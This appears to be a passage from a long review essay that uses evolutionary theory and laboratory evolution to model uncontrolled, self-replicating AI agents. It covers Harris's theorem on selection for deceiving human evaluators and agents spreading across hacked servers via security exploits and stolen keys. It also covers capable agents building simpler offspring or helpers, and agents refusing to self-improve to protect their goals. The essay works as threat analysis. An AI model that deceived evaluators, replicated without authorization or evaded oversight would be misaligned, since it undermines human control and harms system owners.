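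The proofs don't depend on who sets f, so f could also stand for growth in an ecosystem scenario. However, Harris fixes each program's fitness in advance, whereas an uncontrolled agent's growth would depend on how many competitors it had. Harris also leaves out programs that adjust their designs to the state of the population, as well as strategic interaction between lineages. All programs reproduce at the same time, so the advantage of copying sooner, which matters so much in the growth model, appears only if it is counted as part of f.

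The result on deception uses the same theorem. Harris treats fitness as the sum of two parts, one from real capability and one from deceiving human evaluators. If capability can contribute at most 5 and deception at most 2, a program can reach the highest possible fitness, 7, only with the maximum of both. Under η-locking, the population therefore evolves toward maximum capability and maximum deception. Harris suggests allocating computing power by automated, objective tests, which would remove the reward for deceiving people, though programs could still exploit flaws in the tests.

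Capability rises in this result because humans reward it. The proof also assumes that capability and deception vary independently, so that every combination is possible. Capability and low resource use conflict, so no design can maximize both. If low resource use replaced deception in the theorem, it would imply only that the population approaches the best available compromise, which could be a small agent or a large one.

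### How much faster directed change is

In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao ask how quickly a population adjusts when its environment changes. In each generation the environment is in one of two states, and every agent bets on one of them. Agents that bet correctly all leave the same number of offspring, and the rest leave none. Each agent inherits its probability of betting on the first state. A lineage that always bets the same way eventually dies out, because all its members bet wrong in the same generation. The fastest-growing lineage bets on each state as often as that state occurs.

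In the main example, the probability of the first state changes from 40% to 60%. One agent in 10,000 already bets on that state 60% of the time, and the others still bet on it 40% of the time. Under Darwinian evolution, no agent changes its behavior, so the population adapts only as the rare lineage spreads. Under Lamarckian evolution, the other agents also learn. In each generation, they close 10% of the remaining gap between their betting rate and 60%, and they pass on what they learned. Under agent-directed evolution, these agents first generate variants of themselves, each of which closes a random share of the gap, up to half. An external evaluator picks the best variant, which then learns as before.

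| Mechanism | Generations to recover 90% of lost growth | Generations to recover 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | 125 | 145 |
| Lamarckian | 11 | 22 |
| Agent-directed, one variant | 3.4 | 6.2 |
| Agent-directed, five variants | 2.2 | 4.1 |

Darwinian evolution is slow here mostly because the well-adapted lineage starts out so rare, and this version of it has no mutation to produce more such agents. The rarer that lineage is at first, the longer adaptation takes, without limit. Learning and search remove this delay. In the long run, though, learning beats selection alone only if

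λ > 1 − e^(−Δ)

where λ is the share of the gap that learning closes per generation and Δ is the well-adapted lineage's advantage in growth rate. In the example Δ is 0.081, so λ has to exceed 7.8%. When Lo and Zhao lowered it to 1%, Lamarckian evolution took 223 generations to recover 99% of the lost growth, longer than selection alone.

These theorems describe how fast a population adapts, and they would apply equally to one adapting toward simplicity. If the environment favored smaller agents, agents that could search and learn would become small within a few generations, whereas blind variation might take hundreds.

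If the evaluator's target differs from what the environment rewards, search leads agents to the wrong behavior just as quickly, and testing more variants gets them there sooner. Selection eventually corrects the mistake by favoring the lineage that had the right target from the start, but this can be very slow. If the evaluator in the example aimed for 55% instead of 60%, the correct lineage would have a growth advantage of only about 0.5% per generation and would need roughly 1,800 generations to grow from one in 10,000 to half the population. Similarly, an agent that judged its copies by their scores on difficult tasks could keep building large, resource-intensive copies for a long time in an environment that favored copies that use few resources.

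### What the search costs

Lo and Zhao do account for the resources that search uses. Learning uses one unit per generation and each variant uses c, so a generation with n variants uses 1 + cn. The best number of variants minimizes the total resources used in adapting. Searching is worth less on harder problems, where a single variant can close less of the gap. With c = 0.05 and learning that closes 10% of the gap, an agent should test nine variants if a single one could close the whole gap, five if it could close at most half, and three if at most a fifth. If a variant could close at most 0.5% of the gap, the agent shouldn't search at all.

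But in the model, testing variants never reduces an agent's number of offspring. An agent that tests a thousand variants per generation multiplies as fast as one with the same behavior that tests none, so the model can't show whether agents that search would outcompete those that don't if searching took resources away from reproduction. In the example, an agent that ignores the change in the environment leaves about 7.8% fewer offspring per generation, in the long run, than one that is perfectly adapted. If searching reduced an agent's offspring by more than that, agents that never searched would outgrow it, even if it found the best behavior immediately.

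If search uses fewer resources than that, copies that search outgrow the others at first. Once they have found the best behavior, however, a copy that stops searching keeps the benefit without using resources to search, so it outgrows those that continue. Continued search helps only if conditions keep changing, for example because defenders keep changing their methods.

### Whether agents aim their changes well

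Lo and Zhao assume that every variant is a step in the right direction. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) tests something close to this assumption using records from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which coding agents rewrite their own code. For most rewrites, the system randomly picks one task the parent failed, and a language model studies the failure and proposes an improvement. If the proposals were well targeted, the new agent should solve that task more often than the other tasks its parent failed. Across 145 rewrites, new agents solved the chosen task 8.3% of the time and the others 11.6% of the time. The test would almost certainly have detected an advantage of ten percentage points.

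This comparison would not detect a rewrite that helped with every failure equally, but the rewrites had little effect on average. On a benchmark of real software bugs, a typical rewrite fixed about seven tasks out of 58 and broke about six. A simulation then kept the system's rules for choosing parents but used changes that were as likely to hurt as to help. The best simulated agent typically solved 51% of the tasks, compared with 50% for the best real one. Selection among undirected changes is therefore enough to explain the improvement, although it may not be the whole explanation.

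The agents' skill did affect how often their offspring worked. On this benchmark, 49% of attempts produced a working agent when agents rewrote themselves, compared with 33% when the original agent did all the rewriting. The original agent's success rate fell as the agents it edited grew less like itself. In Harris's terms, the better editors mainly wasted fewer offspring.

The proposals in these records came from o1, a model from 2024, and current models may be better at targeting the failures they are given. Even some small models can do this under controlled conditions. In one experiment, Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters, revised its own instructions after a wrong answer. It corrected that answer 20 percentage points more often when it was shown that failure than when it was shown a similar one. With a second small model, the difference was only seven points and could have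 been due to chance. In an earlier experiment, Qwen's revisions also tended to correct the answer that prompted them, but they lowered the overall score by 19 points on average, partly because they disrupted the instructions on length and format.

Selection can also move a population in a direction its designer isn't aiming for. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026), a language model rewrote agents' prompts without access to the market's payment rule, yet that rule still determined whether the agents became cheap or accurate.

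### Capable parents, simple offspring

A capable agent whose goal is to have many descendants may have good reason not to copy itself in full. In the growth model's example, a large agent with $100 can make either one copy of itself that earns a profit of $10 a day or ten small agents that together earn $20 a day. Unless defenders catch the small ones much faster, a parent that can do this calculation will build small ones. It could write a short program that exploits one security weakness, or install its instructions on a smaller model. In Hintze's test, some of the strongest language models already designed simple offspring in the form of small programs that could replicate.

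Intelligent agents could speed up the loss of intelligence in their descendants, because a good designer could shrink an agent in one generation and check that the result worked. Blind evolution would need many small deletions, most of which would break something. Suppose a capable program leaves an average of 1.2 successors, half of them like itself and half minimal, and each minimal program leaves an average of 1.5 exact copies. Each capable program then leaves an average of only 0.6 capable successors, so the capable type dies out and only its minimal descendants survive.

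Going back to a larger model would be harder. A small model probably couldn't design a large one, though it could download one if it had the money and hardware. A text-file agent could simply change the model name in its settings again, if the weaker model recognized when this was worthwhile.

To try to avoid being replaced, a capable parent could build helpers that earn money for it but don't reproduce, much as a queen ant produces workers. This would let a few agents that are expensive to run live off many that are cheap to run. But if a helper began copying itself and keeping its earnings, its copies could outnumber the parent and its other helpers, so the parent would have to design its helpers well enough to prevent this or keep removing those that changed.

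### Agents that refuse to improve

An agent might also decline to build a smarter successor, as the legal scholar Peter Salib argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024). A more capable successor with slightly different goals would threaten its maker for the same reasons that a highly capable AI might threaten people. Giving the successor the same goal doesn't necessarily remove the threat. If each AI gets credit only for the paper clips it makes itself, the two become competitors.

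According to Salib, whether an AI improves itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognizing the danger of doing so, and making a successor share its goals. An AI that can improve itself before it recognizes the danger will go ahead. One that recognizes the danger but can't yet control a successor's goals will hold back, and Salib thinks this order is more likely. Such an agent would have less reason to fear an exact copy, and even less reason to fear a weaker one, so caution about goals could lead it to make simpler successors.

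This caution would shape a population only if nearly all agents shared it. If smarter successors multiplied faster, a single lineage that built them could take over while the others held back. Salib expects AIs to prevent such races by cooperating, and game theory research suggests they may find this easier than people do. Cooperation is much less plausible among agents scattered across hacked machines, because many of the agents would never come into contact.

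Agents that try to keep their goals may also fail to do so. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) starts from Steve Omohundro's argument that a rational agent should never change its goals, because a future self with different goals would no longer pursue the current ones. In its analysis, an agent that optimizes imperfectly can become exponentially less aligned with its original goals as it modifies itself. An agent's reluctance to build smarter successors could erode in the same way, and would erode faster if the lineages that lost it left more copies.

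## Laboratory evolution: shrinking RNA and the price of learning

Biologists have evolved replicating molecules in test tubes and watched them become simpler. They have also bred animals to learn better and recorded what the animals lost as a result. These experiments measure gains and losses that mathematical modelers have to assume.

### A virus that lost its genes

Qβ is a virus that infects bacteria. Its genome is a strand of RNA with genes for the virus's protein coat and for part of its replicase, the enzyme that copies the RNA. In *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967) asked what would happen to this RNA if all it had to do was multiply as fast as possible. They put a little of it in a test tube with purified replicase and a supply of nucleotides, the four building blocks of RNA. After 20 minutes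 they moved about a twelfth of the mixture to a new tube with fresh enzyme and nucleotides.

Mills and colleagues repeated this transfer 74 times. Molecules that finished copying sooner made up more of the sample that started each new tube. To keep favoring the fastest, the researchers shortened the time per tube from 20 minutes to 15, 10, 7 and then 5.

After the fourth transfer, the tubes stopped producing RNA that could infect bacteria. By the ninth, the full-length molecule had disappeared. At the end, the RNA had lost 83% of its length and produced new copies 15 times as fast as the original. The shorter length explains only part of the speedup. A molecule 17% as long needs 17% as many nucleotides, so it should be copied about six times as fast. But the enzyme also added nucleotides 2.6 times as fast, and the two factors multiply to about 15. Mills and colleagues took this as a sign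 that the remaining RNA worked better with the enzyme, so selection had improved the molecule as well as shortening it.

Levisohn and Spiegelman (1969), in *Further Extracellular Darwinian Experiments with Replicating RNA Molecules*, put the length of the product, often called Spiegelman's Monster, at 550 nucleotides, down from 3,600. Many accounts, including *Viruses and Evolution*, mistakenly give it as 218. In later serial transfers with a different set of copying enzymes, one of them from HIV, molecules of 48 and 54 nucleotides appeared after only two transfers and went on to replace the original 220-nucleotide piece of RNA. Manfred Eigen, who worked out the error threshold, showed that short replicating RNA could also form in a tube that held replicase and nucleotides but no RNA. According to *Viruses and Evolution*, this RNA evolved into something like Spiegelman's molecule.

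The RNA shrank because the experimenters supplied what the lost genes had provided. The coat genes were useless without bacteria to infect, and so was the replicase gene, because the enzyme came ready-made and the tube could not turn genes into proteins anyway. In terms of the growth formula, every variant had the same resources and lost the same share of its copies at each transfer, so the variants could differ only in how quickly they copied. The RNA still had to keep the parts that the replicase recognizes, and random fragments of Qβ RNA could not replicate. *Towards open-ended evolution in self-replicating molecular systems* points out that even the full-length RNA was not self-replicating in this experiment, since the enzyme did the copying.

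A text-file replicator similarly depends on the operating system and the company that runs its model. Selection could remove instructions for anything the model can do without them, but not the settings that connect the agent to the model.

Length matters much less to such an agent than it did to the RNA. At 100 megabits per second, 50 kilobytes of text files transfer in about 4 milliseconds, a 4-gigabyte model in a little over 5 minutes, and a terabyte of frontier weights in about 22 hours. Halving the text files would save 2 milliseconds, which is negligible compared with the time needed to open a server account. Halving the terabyte of weights would save 11 hours, but that matters only if agents copy themselves often. An agent that needs a month to earn the money for its next server would shorten its cycle by only about 3% if its terabyte of weights transferred instantly.

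### Adapting to scarcity without getting longer

Levisohn and Spiegelman then cut the supply of one nucleotide to 2% of the normal amount for ten transfers, and to 1% for another forty. At the 1% level, RNA from the end of this experiment doubled every 1.16 minutes, compared with 1.81 minutes for RNA that had evolved with plentiful nucleotides.

Levisohn and Spiegelman found no significant difference in the RNA's length or in how much of the scarce nucleotide it contained, although shrinking further or using less of that nucleotide would have been the obvious solutions. They suspected that small changes in sequence had altered how the RNA folds and thus how well the enzyme used scarce nucleotides. The adapted RNA also did better when any of the other three nucleotides was scarce, and it copied slightly faster than before when all four were plentiful.

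The RNA could evolve resistance to an inhibitor just as easily. With the inhibitor in the tube, a resistant variant doubled every 2.0 minutes and its ancestor every 4.1. Without the inhibitor, both doubled every minute, so the resistance did not slow copying. *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution* describes another experiment, in which RNA became more resistant to ethidium bromide, a chemical that partly blocks copying, through three single-nucleotide changes in 25 transfers.

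In Seoane and Solé's model, simple guessers died out in harsh environments where complex ones survived. The RNA experiments show that a minimal replicator can sometimes adapt to harsh conditions and stay minimal. An AI agent that exploits one security weakness might similarly survive a new defense if a line or two of its code changed. But the experimenters chose conditions in which the RNA could still grow slowly. If defenders closed the weakness altogether, small changes might not be enough.

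### RNA that makes its own copying enzyme

The replicase gene was a useless burden in Spiegelman's tubes, but Norikazu Ichihashi's group in Tokyo built a system in which the RNA needs it. Mizuuchi, Furubayashi and Ichihashi (2022), in *Evolutionary transition from a single RNA replicator to a multiple replicator network*, enclosed the RNA in tiny water droplets in oil. The droplets contained protein-making machinery from bacteria but no ready-made replicase, so the RNA could multiply only if some RNA in the same droplet carried a working replicase gene. After each five-hour round, they kept a fifth of the droplets, added fresh ones, and stirred hard so that droplets merged and split.

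Some copies soon lost the gene and became parasites, multiplying with replicase made by the longer host RNAs that still carried it. The parasites were between about 220 and 1,100 nucleotides long, compared with about 2,000 for the hosts. In a single well-mixed tube, fast-copying parasites can take over until no hosts are left to make replicase. Droplets limit the damage because a parasite can't multiply in a droplet without a host, while hosts in droplets without parasites do well.

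The experiment ran for 240 rounds, or 1,200 hours. It began with one kind of host and ended with three host lineages and two parasite lineages. Their numbers swung widely for most of the experiment, with host lineages going from undetectable to almost the entire host population, but all five lineages persisted together for roughly the last 50 rounds. Mizuuchi and colleagues then tested which hosts' enzymes would copy the most common RNA in each lineage.

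| Lineage at round 228 | Carries the replicase gene | Whose replicase copies it |
|---|---|---|
| Host 1 | yes | its own and host 2's |
| Host 2 | yes | mainly its own |
| Host 3 | yes | largely host 2's |
| Parasite A | no | host 2's only |
| Parasite B | no | all three hosts', but less efficiently |

Host 2 made an enzyme that copied every other lineage, though it got little help in return. The parasites also helped maintain the mixture. In simulations, removing parasite B let host 1 outcompete host 2, because the remaining parasite, A, attacked only host 2. Parasite A then died out too, because only host 2's enzyme copied it.

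When Mizuuchi and colleagues started a new population with just these five molecules, four persisted for at least 22 rounds, but host 3 soon disappeared, perhaps because it depended on a rarer RNA that they had not isolated. Two repeat experiments also produced several coexisting hosts and parasites, with different mutations. However, both started from the mixture at round 76 of the main experiment, so they do not show how often a population starting from a single kind of RNA would diversify.

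Mizuuchi and colleagues describe this outcome as molecules developing complexity. The population became more complex, but the individual molecules did not get longer, and the parasites were much shorter than their ancestor. The experiment shows that a burdensome ability can persist for a long time among competitors that have lost it. An ability can also disappear without a change in size. In an earlier experiment by the same group, roughly 60% of the host RNAs did not make a working replicase and relied on others that did.

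Longer replicators can also evolve under these conditions. The group later started with two RNAs that helped each other, one carrying the replicase gene and the other a gene for a metabolic enzyme. A molecule that carries both genes takes longer to copy, but the two genes always end up in the same droplet. *Emergence of linkage between cooperative RNA replicators encoding replication and metabolic enzymes* reports that such joined molecules appeared. *Darwinian Evolution of Self-Replicating DNA in a Synthetic Protocell* describes DNA that encodes its own copying enzyme and picked up advantageous mutations within ten rounds of evolution inside artificial membranes.

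For AI agents, the equivalent of a droplet would be anything that keeps the benefits of an ability among the copies that have it. Suppose an agent can find new security weaknesses, and only its own copies use the servers it captures. Variants that lose the ability then run out of servers. But if agents leave working attack code or stolen access keys where other agents can pick them up, variants that can't find weaknesses themselves would do just as well with fewer resources. A population could then contain a few capable agents and many simpler ones that depend on them. The RNA experiment can't show which arrangement is more likely on the internet, because the experimenters decided how often the droplets mixed.

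### Guppies bred for larger brains

RNA molecules have no intelligence, so studying them reveals little about the drawbacks of intelligence. Brains are a better comparison. The human brain makes up about 2% of an adult's body weight but uses about 20% of the body's energy at rest.

Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues bred guppies, small freshwater fish, for large or small brains relative to body length, with three lines for each direction of selection. They had to dissect a fish to weigh its brain, so they first let each pair produce at least two broods, according to *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity*. They then weighed the parents' brains and bred from the offspring of the pairs with the largest or smallest relative brain sizes. Early experiments compared fish whose brains differed by about 9%. By the fifth generation, according to *Brain size does not predict learning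 strategies*, the difference was 15.4%, and the large-brained fish had 11.9% more neurons.

In the original experiment, large-brained female guppies outperformed small-brained ones in a numerical learning task. Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2014), in *A larger brain confers a benefit*, found that large-brained males were faster to learn the way through a maze to a female. *The quick are the dead* notes that large-brained guppies also survived better when they lived with predators.

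But the large-brained animals had smaller guts and fewer young, although *Being Smart Comes at a Price* reports that their young were as large as those of small-brained parents. The smaller guts fit the expensive-tissue hypothesis, the idea that animals can meet the energy needs of a larger brain only by shrinking another organ that uses a lot of energy. Later work found that large-brained females also grew more slowly when young, and that their smaller guts did not digest food more efficiently to compensate.

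The benefits of larger brains are more disputed than the drawbacks. The biologists Susan Healy and Candy Rowe questioned whether the number task showed that larger brains improve learning, and *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues, 2013) defended the interpretation that it did. In a later test, 96 females from the same lines faced a task in which the rewarded choice kept switching, and brain size did not predict how they learned. The anthropologist Leslie Aiello, who helped to develop the expensive-tissue hypothesis, told National Geographic (*Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*) that she was wary of extending the result beyond guppies, since other species may make different trade-offs for large brains.

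Because the experimenters chose the parents, this was a breeder scenario, and it doesn't show which fish would have spread if left alone. That would depend on the predators. If large-brained fish had 10% fewer young, those young would need about an 11% better chance of surviving to breed to make up the difference. A larger brain might improve survival that much in a river full of predators but not in a safe tank.

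### Flies bred for learning

Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki selected fruit flies for their ability to learn. In each generation, the flies spent three hours with two foods, one orange-flavored and one pineapple-flavored. One of them contained quinine, a bitter substance that flies can taste but not smell. The experimenters then offered both foods without quinine and bred only from eggs laid on the flavor that had not been bitter. They switched the bitter flavor between generations, so an inborn preference for one fruit would not have helped for long.

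The original flies showed no detectable learning in this test, but within two dozen generations all the selected populations did. They learned faster and remembered for longer. Kawecki's *Evolutionary Ecology of Learning* reports that they also became better at associating smells with being shaken, a task they had not been selected for. Selection for one narrow task had therefore improved a fairly general ability.

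Flies selected for learning survived less well as larvae when food was short. Selected and unselected flies look the same, so the experimenters made each group compete as larvae against a white-eyed strain, with too little food for even half of them to survive. Unselected flies made up about 80% of the survivors in their contests, but flies selected for learning made up only about 55% in theirs. That is a drop from 4 survivors per white-eyed survivor to about 1.2. The better learners also aged faster, with females living 15% shorter lives and males 10% shorter. But under easy conditions they developed as quickly as other flies, grew as large and laid as many eggs when young.

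Selection for other traits can also reduce learning ability. In *Reduced learning ability as a consequence of evolutionary adaptation to nutritional stress* (2008), flies that had adapted to poor food learned less well. In *Learning ability and longevity* (2008), flies that had evolved longer lives learned almost 40% less well when young. But Kawecki found no trade-off between learning and resistance to parasitic wasps.

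Flies have the genetic variation to become better learners, and Kawecki suggests that they haven't done so in nature because the costs outweigh the benefits. The larval experiment is evidence against the idea that smarter variants take over once an environment becomes crowded. The better learners did worst when they had to compete for scarce food, although learning could not help them find more in that experiment.

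The size of these losses can't be carried over to AI. *Nematode mind* points out that a negative relationship between learning and another trait doesn't have to mean that the two compete for resources. The genes that improved the flies' learning may have had harmful side effects instead. A larger AI model, by contrast, certainly needs more memory and computing power, both of which have known prices. But in AI too, the drawbacks of an ability can be invisible in easy conditions, so an experiment that gives AI agents unlimited free computing power would miss most of the disadvantages of greater capability.

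Learning can also reduce the need to inherit knowledge. In another experiment, Mery and Kawecki selected flies to prefer orange, and let some populations learn each generation that pineapple was bitter. Those populations evolved a weaker inborn preference for orange than the ones that could not learn. When selection favored pineapple instead, the populations that could learn evolved the stronger inborn preference. Kawecki tentatively suggests that the flies already leaned toward orange, so learning to prefer it made flies with weaker and stronger inborn preferences behave more alike, whereas learning to prefer pineapple exaggerated their differences. A capable AI agent that can work out a method when needed might likewise lose its written instructions for it, while a weaker agent would have to keep them.

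### When learning costs little

Learning has been less harmful to some other animals. Male worms selected for their ability to learn smells were less active and survived less well, but according to *The quick are the dead* they sired more offspring, so lower survival need not mean lower fitness. In the paper's own study of wild pheasants, however, birds that were slow to unlearn an association lived longer.

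Liefting, Rohmann and colleagues (2019), in *What are the costs of learning?*, tested whether ten generations of selection for fast learning harmed a parasitic wasp in other ways. The selected wasps had as much fat, grew as large and produced as many offspring as unselected ones. Their estimated risk of dying at any given time was 22% higher, but the uncertainty ranged from 12% lower to 69% higher, so selection may still have moderately shortened their lives. The study did not test the wasps in crowded conditions with too little food, where the flies had done badly.

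To look for drawbacks they had not thought to measure, Liefting and colleagues stopped selecting some of the lines for fast learning. If fast learning reduces fitness overall, it should decline once selection for it stops. After 22 generations, these wasps scored about 17 points above the unselected lines on a learning test, while lines that had occasionally been selected again scored 25 points above. The ability was fading slowly, which suggests that it reduces fitness only slightly.

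The same method would work with AI agents. Researchers could select a population for success at difficult tasks, then stop rewarding those tasks and record how quickly agents with smaller models replaced the rest. The result would be weak evidence about agents that have to support themselves unless each agent in the experiment had to pay for its own computing power.

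## Complexity loss in nature, and why complex organisms persist

Like Spiegelman's RNA, many bacteria and animals have lost large parts of their genomes, but for several reasons. A gene can disappear because organisms without it do better (streamlining), because it no longer does anything useful (relaxed selection), or because chance removes it from a population too small for selection to protect it (genetic drift). Only streamlining means that simpler variants outcompeted more complex ones.

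### Ocean bacteria that save on materials

*Pelagibacter ubique* is a bacterium that drifts in the open ocean and feeds on dissolved organic matter. Its group, SAR11, accounts for about a quarter of all microbial cells in the sea. *Genome Streamlining in a Cosmopolitan Oceanic Bacterium* (Giovannoni, Tripp and colleagues, 2005) reported that it had the smallest genome then known for a free-living cell, with 1,308,759 base pairs (the letters of DNA) and 1,354 genes. It can still make all 20 amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, but it has little spare DNA. Typically only three base pairs separate one gene from the next, and the genome contains no broken genes. It also has very few of the regulatory genes that let other bacteria change their behavior when conditions change.

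*Prochlorococcus*, which lives by photosynthesis in the same waters, also has a small genome. *Design and development of synthetic microbial platform cells for bioenergy* reports 1.66 million base pairs and 1,717 proteins for a strain adapted to bright light, and 2.4 million base pairs and 2,275 genes for one adapted to dim light.

*Implications of streamlining theory for microbial ecology* (Giovannoni, Thrash and Temperton, 2014) attributes these genomes to selection for economy. DNA contains nitrogen and phosphorus, which are scarce in the open ocean. A smaller cell also has more surface for its volume, which helps it absorb food. Faster copying is probably not the reason, since several studies have found no correlation between a bacterium's genome size and how long it takes to reproduce.

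*Pelagibacter* grows slowly, dividing about once every two days, and adding nutrients does not speed it up. Marine bacteria with genomes three to four times as large have some of the highest growth rates on record. Deleting genes doesn't make a bacterium grow faster either. *Experimental evolution for the recovery of growth loss due to genome reduction* notes that *E. coli* with reduced genomes grow more slowly than normal, although further evolution in the laboratory can restore much of the lost speed.

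The most successful simple organisms in the sea succeed by needing very few resources, like the variant with the lowest R* in the growth model, not by multiplying quickly. The closest AI equivalent would be an agent that runs a small model on whatever idle computing power is always available, rather than one that spreads quickly through a network.

The streamlining explanation works only in very large populations, where selection can act on the tiny benefit of losing a single gene. But estimates of effective population size, which determines how strongly chance affects evolution, are often too low for the theory, even though the cells are extremely abundant. *Evolution of small prokaryotic genomes* lists alternatives, including selection for strains with high mutation rates and the loss of genes for DNA repair. For *Prochlorococcus*, at least, *Strong Genome-Wide Selection Early in the Evolution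 of Prochlorococcus Resulted in a Reduced Genome* concludes that strong selection early in its history removed many genes that each had a small effect.

### Symbionts that lose genes by chance

*Buchnera* is a bacterium that lives inside aphids and makes amino acids missing from their diet of plant sap. *Dynamics of Insect–Microbiome Interaction Influence Host and Microbial Symbiont* reports that the bacterium's genome has shrunk to less than 0.7 million base pairs over about 200 million years. It has roughly 600 genes, whereas its free-living relative *E. coli* has more than 4,000.

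Every new aphid starts with a small sample of its mother's bacteria. *Surfing the vegetal pole in a small population* cites an estimate of about 1,800 *Buchnera* cells per egg. In small populations, chance can outweigh selection. The rule of thumb is that drift dominates when

|s| < 1/(2Nₑ)

where s is the difference in fitness that a gene makes and Nₑ is the effective population size. If Nₑ were 1,800, selection could not reliably preserve a gene that improved fitness by less than about 0.03%. If Nₑ were a billion, the threshold would be more than half a million times lower. The real Nₑ of *Buchnera* also depends on the number of aphids and how they reproduce, so 1,800 only illustrates the effect.

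Genomes that shrink through drift, as in symbionts, often contain broken genes that have not yet disappeared, while genomes streamlined by selection contain hardly any. Selection still acts on the symbiont *Buchnera*, however. *Ecological and Temporal Constraints in the Evolution of Bacterial Genomes* reports that *Buchnera* has extra copies of genes for making two amino acids its host needs.

A population of AI agents could go through similar bottlenecks if defenders deleted nearly all of it. Whether the few survivors were simple or capable might depend mostly on luck. But there would be less random damage for drift to spread between takedowns, because files don't pick up random damage each time an agent copies them. An agent with an internet connection can also download a tool it has lost, whereas *Buchnera* has little chance of regaining lost genes because it lives sealed off from other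 bacteria.

### Parasites that no longer need their genes

Myxozoans are microscopic parasites of fish and worms. They belong to the same group as jellyfish and corals, but most consist of only a few cells. *Genomic insights into the evolutionary origin of Myxozoa within Cnidaria* (Chang, Neuhof and colleagues, 2015) reports 5,533 genes in the myxozoan *Kudoa iwatai*, compared with 16,839 in its free-living relative *Hydra* and about 18,000 in a sea anemone. Many of the missing genes help build and coordinate a body with many kinds of cells.

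Parasitism does not always lead to such simplification. *Polypodium hydriforme*, the closest known relative of the myxozoans, develops inside the eggs of sturgeon and paddlefish, then emerges, grows a mouth and lives freely for a while. It has kept its tentacles and gut, and it has 17,440 genes.

Gene loss also does not show that selection favored a small genome. Weber, Paulini and Blaxter (2025), in *Myxozoan parasite genomes assembled from contaminated host data reveal extensive gene order conservation*, describe two more *Kudoa* genomes as "reduced, but not streamlined". They have only 5,316 and 5,814 predicted proteins, but repetitive DNA makes up 46% of one genome and 39% of the other. Strong selection for a small genome would probably have removed much of this repetitive DNA. Relaxed selection, perhaps with some drift, fits the evidence better, though Weber and colleagues found only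 weak evidence that selection is less effective in *Kudoa* than in free-living relatives.

| Organism | Way of life | Genome (million base pairs) | Genes | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pelagibacter ubique* | free-living in the ocean | 1.3 | 1,354 | selection for economy |
| *Prochlorococcus*, bright-light strain | free-living in the ocean | 1.66 | 1,717 | selection for economy |
| *Buchnera* | inside aphids | 0.64 | about 600 | drift and relaxed selection |
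| *Kudoa iwatai* | parasite of fish | 22.5 | 5,533 | relaxed selection, perhaps drift |
| *Myxobolus honghuensis* | parasite of fish | 206 | 15,433 | some genes lost, others gained |
| *Polypodium hydriforme* | parasite in fish eggs | 561 | 17,440 | little reduction |

*Myxobolus honghuensis*, a myxozoan parasite, has an extremely simple body but almost three times as many genes as *Kudoa iwatai*. Guo, Atkinson and colleagues (2022), in *A myxozoan genome reveals mosaic evolution in a parasitic cnidarian*, found that *M. honghuensis* had lost many nerve and immune genes but had more genes for invading tissue and resisting stress than its relatives. An AI agent living on other people's systems might likewise lose its general abilities and become better at breaking into those systems.

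### Why some organisms have to stay complex

*Prochlorococcus* has lost catalase, an enzyme that breaks down hydrogen peroxide. Sunlight can produce enough peroxide in sterile seawater within hours to kill a pure culture of *Prochlorococcus*. In the ocean, other microbes keep it alive. They destroy peroxide to protect themselves, and peroxide passes easily through cell membranes, so this also lowers the level in the water around them.

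Morris, Lenski and Zinser (2012), in *The Black Queen Hypothesis*, turned this case into a general theory. In the card game Hearts, players try to avoid taking the queen of spades, but somebody always ends up with it. Similarly, a cell benefits from dropping a costly function if its neighbors perform it and the product leaks out. The benefit B is the share of a scarce resource that the cell saves. The cost C depends on how much help it gets. If a cell with no protection at all could not grow, then in the simplest version of the model

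C = (k_M − k)/k_M

where k_M is the protection the cell needs for full growth and k is the protection its neighbors provide. Losing the function pays when B is greater than C, or when

k/k_M > 1 − B

Catalase contains iron, so a *Prochlorococcus* cell without it needs about 0.2% less iron. Losing catalase therefore benefits the cell only while neighbors provide more than 99.8% of the protection it needs. Even with this small saving, Morris and colleagues calculate that a single mutant's descendants could make up 99% of the world's *Prochlorococcus* in less than 125 years. If a function used half of a cell's supply of a scarce resource, losing it would benefit the cell even if neighbors provided only a little more than half of what the cell needed from that function.

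As cells without the function spread, help from the cells that still perform it becomes scarcer, until losing the function harms a cell as much as it helps. This limits simplification. Some cells must still perform the function, but they can be rare. Fewer than 1% of the cyanobacteria in the ocean convert nitrogen gas into a form living things can use, although much of the ocean depends on this nitrogen.

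Morris and colleagues also suggest that the same organisms may end up performing several of these functions. A cell that needs 100 units of a resource saves 10% by dropping a function that uses 10. Dropping another function of the same size then saves 11%, because the cell now needs only 90 units. So simple cells gain more from each further loss than complex ones do. The result could be many simple organisms that depend on a few complex ones.

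But neighbors don't always leak enough. In *Limits to the evolution of metabolic dependency in spatially structured microbial communities*, *E. coli* mutants that could not make an amino acid had an advantage over normal cells only if researchers added amino acids or if leakage exceeded a threshold. Clusters of mutants did especially badly because they used up the small local supply. *Genome-driven evolutionary game theory helps understand the rise of metabolic interdependencies in microbial communities* adds that the appearance of such mutants does not guarantee that they will coexist stably with the producers. Leakage doesn't explain all streamlining either. Giovannoni and colleagues point out that much of what *Pelagibacter* lost was the ability to respond to changing conditions, which no neighbor can provide.

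If AI agents could get leaked attack code and access keys only from one another, some capable agents would have to remain. But AI developers also supply capability through open-weight models and paid access, and would continue to do so even if every capable agent in the wild disappeared. Morris and colleagues expect that when unrelated organisms provide enough help without competing for the same resources, simpler mutants will drive their more complex ancestors extinct. A whole population of agents could therefore lose an ability as long as people kept providing it.

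### Is genome reduction the rule?

Wolf and Koonin (2013), in *Genome reduction as the dominant mode of evolution*, argue that gene loss is normal in evolution and not limited to parasites and ocean bacteria. Their evidence comes from reconstructions of ancestral genomes, in which researchers compare the genes of living species, place the species on an evolutionary tree, and work out which gains and losses best explain the genes each has today.

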